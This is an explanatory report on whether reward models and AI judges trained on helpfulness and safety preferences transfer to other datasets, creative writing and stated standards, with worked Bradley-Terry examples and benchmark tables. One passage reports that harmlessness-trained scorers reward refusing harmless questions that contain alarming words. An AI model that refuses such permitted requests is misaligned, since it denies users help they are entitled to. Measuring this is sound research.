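# Does a Learned Quality Score Transfer to New Domains? Evidence, Limits and How to Validate It

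## What does a scorer learn, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

A scorer is a model that takes a piece of work, usually AI-written text, and returns a number meant to measure its quality. Developers use these numbers to train language models, pick the best of several drafts and filter data. Most scorers in use learned from human judgements of whether an assistant's answer was helpful and whether it was safe, but people now also apply them to fiction, code, humour and research. Whether that works depends on what the scorer learned in training, which has a fairly simple mathematical form.

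### From preferences to a direction

Training usually starts from preference pairs. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting data as trios, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

A trio records a choice and no score, so the developer needs a rule that links the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and first served to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each item a score r and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference:

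P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the Bradley-Terry rule assumes about people. Each response has one fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. Disagreement between annotators is then noise around a single true score, which is easier to accept for arithmetic than for poems. They also note that a public ranking of 130 chatbots drew on 1.7 million comparisons, so every chatbot appeared in thousands, while a response in a preference dataset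 typically appears in only one. That is too few to estimate the response's score directly, so the scorer has to predict it from features of the text. The question of transfer arises because a scorer that works from features will give a sonnet a score even if its training data contained no sonnets.

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to this job. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations. In the default design, which Nathan Lambert sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer takes the final activations at the last piece of the text, h, and maps them to a single number:

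r = w·h

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. Many implementations also add a constant, which cancels when two scores are compared. This layer is the scalar head, and w is the score direction. The score rises as h moves along w and stays the same when h moves at right angles to it. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts this head into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the predicted preference depends only on w·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)). The scorer gets a pair right when this quantity is positive, which means that the step from the rejected response to the chosen one points at least roughly the same way as w.

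### A worked example

For example, if a representation has only two entries, accuracy and originality, training on helpfulness pairs might produce the weights w = (2, 1). Response A is accurate but unoriginal, at (0.8, 0.2), and response B is at (0.5, 0.6). A scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.8, and B scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.6. A's lead of 0.2 means it should be preferred to B 55% of the time.

Now suppose a poetry editor compares the same two texts by a standard equivalent to weights of (0.5, 2). A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.45, so the order reverses and B should win 66% of the time. The scorer measured both features correctly but gave them the wrong weights for poetry.

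An accuracy figure could easily hide this. The two weight vectors are about 49 degrees apart, and they agree on every pair in which one response is better on both features. If the differences between responses pointed in all directions equally often, the helpfulness scorer would still agree with the editor on about 73% of pairs. All its errors would be on pairs where one response is more original and the other is more accurate, and those are probably the pairs a poetry editor cares about.

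Real reward models are more complicated than two numbers and a pair of weights. Training normally changes h as well as w. *CRISP* (2026), which builds reward models for cultural propriety, fine-tunes the whole language model together with the head. The vector w is therefore meaningful only with the h it was trained with, and comparing the raw w of two separately trained models makes little sense. Some models have no single direction. *BaseReward* (2025) reports better results for models that score images and text when the head is a small two-layer network, and Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, had to average 19 directions to get one for ArmoRM, which scores 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt.

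A single direction can also leave out information that h contains. Luo and colleagues trained one head on a broad preference dataset and then extracted 100 other directions from the same kind of features. On humour pairs, the trained head of their smaller model reached 69.0%, while the best of the 100 reached 96.4%. Picking the best of 100 on a test of about 80 examples inflates its score, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the features contained much of the information needed to judge humour and that w gave it little weight.

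### Probes, differences of means and judges

A researcher can also look for a direction without training a reward model, for example by using a linear probe. The researcher freezes a language model, records its activations on good and bad examples, and fits a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to tell them apart. The classifier's weights are the direction. Sun and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry model with linear features is logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, so a probe fitted to preference pairs in this way is a reward model in which only the scalar head is trained.

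The other way, which needs no fitting, is to subtract the average activation over the bad examples from the average over the good ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with paired data, the subtraction cancels whatever the two examples in a pair share, such as the topic. If the logistic fit to paired differences starts from w = 0, its first step is exactly along this same difference of means. Later steps turn away from it as the pairs the fit already ranks correctly lose influence.

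How far a fitted probe's direction departs from the difference of means can affect transfer. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts the probe to cancel the interference and so misses the truth direction, whereas the difference of means finds it. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a fitted probe can separate the classes better when their averages do not mark the best split. The difference of means also absorbs anything on which good and bad examples differ on average, such as length if the good essays in the sample are longer.

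In practice, the methods can produce very different directions. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) built directions that separate rhetorical from genuine questions in social-media posts. Two kinds of fitted probe gave almost identical directions, but their cosine similarity with the difference of means (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter data and around 0.5 on Reddit data.

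A judge is a language model that receives the work and an instruction and answers with a rating or a choice. It has no w to inspect, and its criterion comes largely from the wording of the instruction. For harmlessness, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prompts the judge to say whether a response is offensive or aids a dangerous act. For data from the forum Reddit, it prompts the judge to predict which of two answers readers would upvote. Changing a judge's criterion therefore requires only editing a sentence of the instruction, whereas changing a reward model's requires new preference data. It remains uncertain whether the judge interprets "original" or "moving" the same way as the people whose standard counts.

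### What changes when the domain changes

Here, a domain is a kind of work, the people who judge it and the standard they apply. In a content shift, the material changes but the standard doesn't, as when a scorer moves from cooking questions to tax questions and labelers still ask which answer helps more. In a criterion shift, the standard changes, as with the poetry editor, who read the same texts. The more general terms in machine-learning theory are covariate shift and concept shift. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, and concept shift as a change in the distribution of labels for a given input. For a scorer, the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the winner.

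Content shift can make a scorer's rankings worse even when the standard of quality stays the same. Suppose the two responses in every training pair of the worked example had been equally original. The difference in originality would always be zero, so the scorer could not learn a weight for it from the data, and the value in w would depend only on how training began. That arbitrary value would then affect the ranking of material where originality varies.

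The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is clear in theory but can break down in practice. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the source and target material do not overlap. The measure compares how each side would label the same item, but if safety annotators never saw a sonnet, their data doesn't determine how they would have ranked two of them. Chen and Xia instead match each source item with nearby target items and compare the labels across the matches. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on what counts as nearby. A more direct approach, if the budget allows, is to have both groups of labelers judge the same items.

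Published studies rarely do this, and they use "domain" in several senses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats a preference domain as a dataset with its own prompts, response styles and annotation protocol, so two helpfulness datasets count as two domains. If accuracy drops from one to the other, the cause may be unfamiliar questions or labelers with a different idea of helpfulness, and the drop alone isn't enough to tell which. The six "domains" in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are closer to skills, including mathematics and factuality.

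### Three claims in "it transfers"

In the weakest sense, a scorer transfers if it ranks better work above worse in the new domain. This is enough for choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, because only the order matters there, as Sun and colleagues stress.

A stronger claim is that scores mean the same thing across domains, so that a 1.8 for a poem is worth a 1.8 for a recipe. Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee this. It uses only the differences between scores, and labelers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the predicted probabilities for those comparisons. A scorer could add 3 to every poem's score and still pass every test that ranks responses to the same prompt, but a filter that keeps everything above 1.5 would then let nearly all the poems through. More generally, *ResponseRank*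 (2025) states that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), scores in the classical model are determined only if the network of comparisons is connected.

The most demanding claim is that training a model to raise the score produces better work. Such training pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs, including kinds that no test set contained. Malik and colleagues found that, even for familiar skills, choosing the reward model with the top benchmark score does not ensure a good model after training.

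The common measures mainly assess ranking. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the preferred item the higher score, and chance is 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits unpaired examples labeled good or bad. It is the probability that a random good item outscores a random bad one, and chance is 0.5. The two measures can differ. If a good and a bad recipe score 5 and 4, and a good and a bad poem score 2 and 1, pairwise accuracy on these two pairs is 100%, but AUROC over the four items is 0.75 because the bad recipe outscores the good poem.

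Neither figure shows that two scorers agree. When Yao and colleagues tested probes from one dataset on the other, AUROC stayed around 0.7 to 0.8. Yet probes from different datasets often shared less than a fifth of their top-ranked examples on the same corpus.

### Why helpfulness and safety, and what RewardBench tests

The usual training targets date from the first chat assistants. A language model learns to predict the next word on a web page, which is a different goal from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to close this gap, aiming for models that were "helpful, honest and harmless". They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses, and stated explicitly that the result reflected the contractors' and researchers' preferences, not human values in general.

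Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reasoned in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately because the two often conflict. Crowdworkers either asked for help and picked the better answer, or tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. They mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Scorers that learned mainly one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, so the criterion mattered even within the standard training data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that Anthropic's dataset still had over 28,000 downloads a month in October 2026,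 and that more than 501 public reward models had been trained on it.

The main tests focus on the same targets. The core of RewardBench holds 2,985 trios, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat with trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning, meaning mathematics and code. Lambert and colleagues chose many of the pairs so that the better answer wins for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the worse one. Top models are now close to the ceiling on the benchmark's measure, pairwise accuracy, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes, though it still uses the benchmark.

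Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the scorer must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The sections cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties, where several answers are equally right. The ties section tests slightly more than ranking, because it also checks that the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

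*LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists offshoots of RewardBench for instruction-following, images, retrieval and agents, and adds its own for law. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also uses RM-Bench, which penalises scorers that prefer polish to substance. But *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) observes that the general benchmarks mostly use broad rubrics such as correctness and helpfulness. Neither RewardBench nor its successor isolates pairs of stories or poems that are equally correct but differ in artistry. On such pairs, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 52.7% for standard reward models.

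## How far do reward models trained on helpfulness and safety carry over?

RewardBench and creative writing differ in their texts, their labelers and the standard those labelers apply, so a drop in accuracy from one to the other is hard to interpret. It helps to start with a much smaller change, by testing the model on a second dataset whose labelers judged texts for the same quality.

### Another dataset with the same label

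Le and colleagues used three datasets of helpfulness preferences and three of harmlessness preferences. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three datasets of the same kind. This produces a transfer matrix, a table of a scorer's accuracy for every combination of training and test domain. The tables below give pairwise accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's own labels.

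| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
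| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a scorer trained on HelpSteer3 is 61.0% accurate, compared with 72.6% for the same kind of scorer trained on Anthropic's data. Chance is 50%, so the HelpSteer3 scorer keeps about half of the other's advantage over guessing. Averaged over Llama and a second model, Qwen, accuracy falls by 8.4 points when a scorer trained on one helpfulness dataset is tested on another.

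For harmlessness, transferred models fall only 2.0 points short of the in-domain ceiling on average, but individual results vary widely in both directions. The Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF falls 9.9 points short of the ceiling on RAIL, while the model trained on RAIL beats the PKU-SafeRLHF model by 7.2 points on the PKU-SafeRLHF test. Good transfer from one dataset to another therefore doesn't imply good transfer in the other direction. The "ceiling" is only the score that one training recipe reached with in-domain data, and training on data from elsewhere can beat it.

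These models were a reference point for Le and colleagues, whose main subject was weak-to-strong generalisation, the attempt to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The idea is meant for tasks that people can't label reliably. A small teacher model learns from the dataset's labels and then labels new pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter student learns only from the teacher's labels. For a teacher and student that both start from source dataset S, two metrics describe the result on target dataset T:

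Absolute OOD Gain = student's accuracy on T − teacher's accuracy on T

Net Transfer Score = Absolute OOD Gain − max(0, teacher's accuracy on S − student's accuracy on S)

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data is data unlike the training data. The Net Transfer Score is the student's gain over its teacher on OOD data minus its shortfall on the dataset it was trained on. For example, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with a labeling method called SEAM beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data but fell 15.67 points behind it on HelpSteer3, so its Net Transfer Score was −5.72.

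Gains on the training dataset often did not carry over to others. A Llama student trained with the plain method on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that data but only matched it on RAIL. However, both metrics compare the student with a teacher that may also have transferred badly, so an inaccurate student can still get a positive value. The plain Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 had an Absolute OOD Gain of 1.5 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data, but its accuracy there was 54.4%, compared with 75.7% on HelpSteer3.

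Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces general features from pretraining with features specific to one dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring (ANCHOR), keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the mean squared distance between the student's and the copy's final-layer activations on the response. This raised the same Llama student from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic's data, from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback and from 75.7% to 77.6% in its training domain. Early stopping helped less. The weakest of the three penalties they tried worked best, and the best student was not the one whose activations had moved least, so some drift from the pretrained model seems useful.

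The improvement also held when Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses. The plain student was right 45.2% of the time and the anchored one 48.9%, compared with 25% by chance. A plain student trained on UltraFeedback reached 53.6%.

However, ANCHOR mostly repairs the damage from weak labels and doesn't remove the drop in performance from changing datasets. Across all transfers between datasets, anchored students scored an average of 5.45 points below the in-domain ceiling. Models trained on the datasets' own labels, with no weak teacher, scored 5.22 points below it.

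Anchoring failed most clearly when Qwen moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data. The anchored student slightly outperformed its teacher on HelpSteer3 but had a Net Transfer Score of −2.61, and neither changing the penalty's strength nor anchoring other layers solved the problem. Llama's score on the same move was +8.19. Both students still did poorly on the new data, with 56.8% for Qwen and 61.2% for Llama. Most of the difference between their transfer scores comes from their teachers, which scored 59.4% for Qwen and 53.0% for Llama.

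Both the content and the criterion shift between these datasets, and Le and colleagues say that their design can't separate the two. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (pieces of words) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's data. The standards for judging responses also differ. Anthropic's crowdworkers simply chose between two responses, HelpSteer3 combines graded preferences from several annotators, and GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses on several dimensions.

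One result suggests that a lack of ability is not the main obstacle to transfer. In SEAM, the pretrained strong model writes rationales based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. A Qwen student trained this way on HelpSteer3 reached 67.6% on Anthropic's data, 9 points more than a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's real labels, although it reached only 64.2% on HelpSteer3 itself. Training on the real labels apparently taught the model something that helps on HelpSteer3 but reduces accuracy on other data.

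### From helpfulness to harmlessness and back

When the labels measure a different quality, even a simple feature can switch from predicting the preferred response to predicting the rejected one. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but in only 43% of its harmlessness pairs, where it is often a short refusal. A scorer that had learned only to favour length would therefore do better than chance on the helpfulness pairs and worse than chance on the harmlessness pairs.

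Tanwar and Atanasova measured the extent of such reversals. They trained six base models on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both from Anthropic's data, with three random seeds for every combination, giving 54 reward models. The table shows their average accuracy on some of the paired tests in RewardBench.

| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval Easy (strong answer against weak answer) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
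| LLMBar Adversarial Neighbor (wrong answer looks helpful) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| Refusals Dangerous (refusing is right) | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest Should Respond (harmless question with alarming words) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness models' 17.8% accuracy on AlpacaEval is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. They gave the weaker answer the higher score in 82.2% of pairs, so reversing the sign of their scores would make them nearly as accurate as the helpfulness models. Their scores did reflect the difference between good and bad answers, but in the wrong direction. RewardBench 2's factuality test has four candidates instead of two, so the helpfulness models' 27.7% there is close to the chance level of 25% and does not indicate a reversal.

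On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the harmlessness models outperform the helpfulness models, reversing the order on AlpacaEval. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on harmlessness makes a reward model more robust to answers that are only superficially helpful. But the harmlessness models may simply give low scores to anything that looks like a full and eager answer. They would then fail on AlpacaEval, where such answers are good, and succeed on LLMBar, where the bad answers are designed to look this way. The 17.8% result makes this explanation more plausible.

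A similar doubt applies to part of Tanwar and Atanasova's neuron analysis. They set to zero the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in each model. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and raised it on some helpfulness tests, including by 17.6 points on AlpacaEval Easy. They infer that these neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. But on nearly every paired test, the single-objective models' accuracy moved towards 50%, from above or below, and the scores themselves clustered around zero. Weakening the signal behind the score would be enough to produce both changes.

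Training on both kinds of data did not combine the strengths of the single-objective models. Tanwar and Atanasova measure this with retention, the share of items the mixed model ranks correctly among those that at least one single-objective model ranks correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, and ranged from 0.96 on AlpacaEval Hard to 0.24 on LLMBar Adversarial Neighbor.

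Retention adds little to the mixed model's own accuracy here, because when one specialised model is wrong, the other is usually right. At least one is therefore right on almost every item, which makes retention roughly equal to the mixed model's accuracy. On LLMBar Adversarial Neighbor, retention is 0.24 and accuracy is 21.4%. On the test of refusing offensive requests, they are 0.87 and 87.0%. The accuracies also show that the mixed models behaved like the helpfulness models on ordinary questions and much more like the harmlessness models on offensive requests, rather than settling midway between the two.

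In the neuron analysis, the highly active neurons of the helpfulness and harmlessness models overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution over layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered them by at most 1.2. Group size may explain part of that difference, since at 50% overlap the shared group is twice as large as either objective-specific group.

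Tanwar and Atanasova then copied activations from the specialised models into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.04. This is decent evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons when a request is risky, but there is little evidence that they do otherwise.

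These results come from very small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and the penalty for mixing shrinks quickly with size. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's accuracy on Anthropic's own validation data was about 6 points below the average of the specialised models at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. Competition for neurons may therefore matter much less in the larger reward models that developers use. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the reversal between single-objective models, because a larger model trained only on harmlessness pairs is still not trained to recognise what makes an answer useful.

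A related trade-off does appear in larger chat models. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, started from a Llama 3 model that gave harmless responses 46.7% of the time. Preference training on safety data alone raised this to 90.4% but lowered the model's helpfulness win rate from 50% to 35.9%. Training on helpfulness data alone raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered the harmless response rate to 30.0%.

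Huang and colleagues blame the prompts more than the helpfulness and safety standards. A typical safety prompt leaves little room for a helpful answer. On such prompts, more than 30% of their model's responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses instead of 16 did not help. When they rewrote prompts so that a good answer had to be both safe and useful, training on the new data improved the average result across the two goals by 4.6%.

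The helpfulness models' 0.2% on Refusals Dangerous reflects a criterion shift, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on dangerous requests. A labeler judging helpfulness picks the answer that does what the user wants, while one judging harmlessness picks the refusal. XSTest Should Respond looks more like a content shift. The people who labeled the harmlessness data would presumably not want an assistant to refuse an innocent question because it contains an alarming word. But they mostly saw conversations in which someone was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a scorer can do well on such data by always rewarding refusal. The harmlessness models score 5.8% on XSTest Should Respond because that rule fails on questions that deserve an answer.

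### Creative writing

Safety and helpfulness labels both concern whether a response serves its user without doing harm, but much of that is irrelevant to judging a story. The 52.7% average for standard reward models comes from WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, which has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Twenty language models wrote the responses, ranging from poems to advertising copy. An automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical or factual errors, and trained annotators rated the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

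At least one of the four scalar reward models in *Beyond Correctness* did better than chance. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, while guessing on 1,200 pairs would score within 3 points of 50% about 95% of the time. The paper treats the four models' average as indistinguishable from chance, but that average is slightly suspect. The English results printed for two quite different models are identical in seven of eight genres, which is probably an error.

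The paper emphasizes how unstable the models are across genres, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry. Almost all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contains about 11 pairs. The difference between 2 and 9 correct out of 11 is suggestive, but the genre results as a whole are too noisy to support firm conclusions about which kinds of writing a scorer can handle.

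Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better on average. The best, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Fourteen language models prompted as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with extended reasoning had no consistent advantage. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning, but something else about the best model must matter, such as its base model or training data.

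The model's success still matters because it shows that the labels are not just noise, but it is less clear what the model learned. Preferred and rejected English responses were only loosely matched for length. The standard deviation of length was 1,802 for preferred responses and 593 for rejected ones, so unusually long or short texts were more often preferred. A baseline given only surface features, such as length, format and wording, would show how much of the 81.8% requires any judgement of quality.

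The human ceiling is also uncertain. Requiring two of three annotators to agree excludes nothing when there are only two options, because three people always produce a majority, even if they choose at random. Annotators choosing at random would each agree with the majority 75% of the time on average. New annotators judging the finished pairs would give a fairer estimate of the ceiling.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs of texts. Professional writers or other experts labeled four of the datasets, and crowdworkers labeled the fifth. The reward model Skywork-8B has 93% accuracy on RewardBench but 60.5% on this benchmark. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained their own models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and expert-edited versions of them, assuming that the edited versions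 were better. The best of these models reached 74.3% on the benchmark.

| Dataset in the benchmark | Skywork-8B | Best purpose-trained model | AI-text detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic Mirror (human against AI) | 90.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice (AI against AI or human) | 68.1% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP (AI drafts and expert edits) | 54.2% | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic (human against human) | 34.0% | 67.3% | 47.3% |
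| LM Arena (AI against AI, crowd labels) | 55.8% | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | 60.5% | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The last column shows results for Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that serves as a kind of surface baseline. It does not measure literary merit, but it still beats Skywork-8B overall because the experts preferred human writing and Pangram can identify it. Without Synthetic Mirror, the averages fall to 53.0% for Skywork-8B, 56.2% for Pangram and 67.9% for the purpose-trained model. Skywork-8B's result is then almost the same as the average in *Beyond Correctness*.

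Style Mimic is the most interesting of the five because it contains no AI text. It pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by creative writing students. Skywork-8B matched the expert label on only 34.0% of these pairs, so like the harmlessness models on AlpacaEval, it detected a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction. The purpose-trained model matched the label on 67.3%, although it was trained only on edited AI paragraphs. This points to a criterion shift, since a thousand examples of what editors improve were enough to turn a below-chance result into a fairly good one.

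The same model fell to 51.0% on LM Arena, where the labels come from the crowd. The drop may reflect a second criterion shift, from the taste of professional writers to that of ordinary users, but the result doesn't prove it. The texts in LM Arena can also be several times longer than the training paragraphs, and the labels are hard to predict, since none of the models tested got more than 60%.

As a further check, nine professional writers ranked drafts and edited versions in 100 sets of three, and the purpose-trained model agreed with them 66% of the time. The writers preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 55% of the time when the model's scores differed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Whether 66% is low or close to the best achievable depends on how often two of the writers would agree on the same pair.

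Most of the language models in these two writing studies date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best ones now available. GPT-4o, one of the judges Chakrabarty and colleagues tested, chose the AI text in 92.5% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs, while OpenAI's later o3 got 67.7% of them right. The scores help explain how transfer fails, but they are a poor guide to what a judge built on a current model could do.

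### Standards stated in the prompt

In the writing benchmarks, the reward model's input is a prompt and a story, with no indication that the standard has changed, so it scores the story by whatever it learned from helpfulness data. A fairer test might be to spell out the new standard and check whether the model can follow it.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that comes close to testing only this. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four responses whose style varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four new versions of the prompt, each designed to make a different response the best. When the task is to define armed robbery, for instance, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

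The same four responses are ranked under every prompt, so a scorer with a fixed preference for one style does no better than chance. If it always ranked the formal answer first, it would pick the best response for exactly 25% of prompts, and its pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%. Any score above those levels means that the prompt changed the ranking in the right direction.

Of 24 reward models and judging set-ups, the best picked the right response 49.27% of the time, and the best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. Reward models can thus follow a stated standard to some extent, but not reliably. The texts stay the same while the standard changes, so this is almost purely a criterion shift. It is easier than the shift to creative writing, however, because the prompt describes what is wanted and the qualities involved, such as a casual tone, are fairly concrete.

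Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The model that most often picked the right response, a large Qwen3 model asked to rank all four responses at once, gave the same ranking for all three wordings in only 16% of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller scalar reward model, was almost as accurate (49.16%) and gave the same ranking in 58% of cases. Zhou and Li checked 20% of the items by hand, but the prompts are AI-written and some may suit more than one response, so even careful readers might score well below 100%.

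A judge model's standard can depend on a single word, and training can change that word's effect. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages from the raw pretrained model to the finished assistant. Training makes a model's own stories more predictable, so they tested whether it also makes the model favour predictable stories as a judge. They found no clear sign of this, and estimated that any such shift is at most about 5 percentage points on the pairs of stories that differ most in predictability.

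To check that the judges could do the task at all, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which story was better, every model chose the intact one at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two pretrained models still chose it 95% and 88% of the time, but the five trained models, surprisingly, did so only 13% to 48% of the time. Most of the trained models were close to guessing and tended to choose whichever text came first. Zephyr after its first stage of training was not guessing, since it chose the scrambled text 87% of the time and put 99% of its probability on the two permitted answers combined.

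For the two models that had been through only the first stage of training, repeating the check in each model's usual chat format made little difference, but changing "creative" to "better" restored their performance. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that Zephyr had come to treat "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text was good. The material stayed the same and only the word for the criterion changed, so the failure lies in how the judge interprets "creative".

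Trained judges may still be able to assess creativity. On real story pairs, which contain no scrambled text, their choices under "creative" varied from pair to pair and did not depend only on position. Nik Khah and Bahreini did not compare those choices with human ratings of creativity, and they tested only small models. They found that under "creative" the trained judges favoured longer stories more strongly than the pretrained ones had, which is a reason to control for length in any comparison that uses such a judge.

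## Do language models have an internal direction for "good" that holds across domains?

The reward models in the transfer tests learned from human labels, and part of what they learned applied only to the dataset it came from. A scorer might transfer better if it could use a direction already inside the language model along which good things of any kind lie higher than bad ones. Two studies from 2026 found directions that partly fit this description, and both work on material that wasn't used to construct them. However, one tracks which tasks a model would choose and the other tracks how confident the model is of succeeding, and neither is the same as the quality of finished work.

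### Which tasks a model would choose

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used a chat model's choices instead of ratings. They showed the model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and had it pick one to carry out. The pool held 6,000 tasks, including ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. A task's utility is higher the more often the model picks it, after adjusting for the tasks it was paired with. The method is similar to the Bradley–Terry model but assumes normally distributed noise.

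They then fitted a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations at the end of the request, before it had written any answer:

predicted utility = w·x + b

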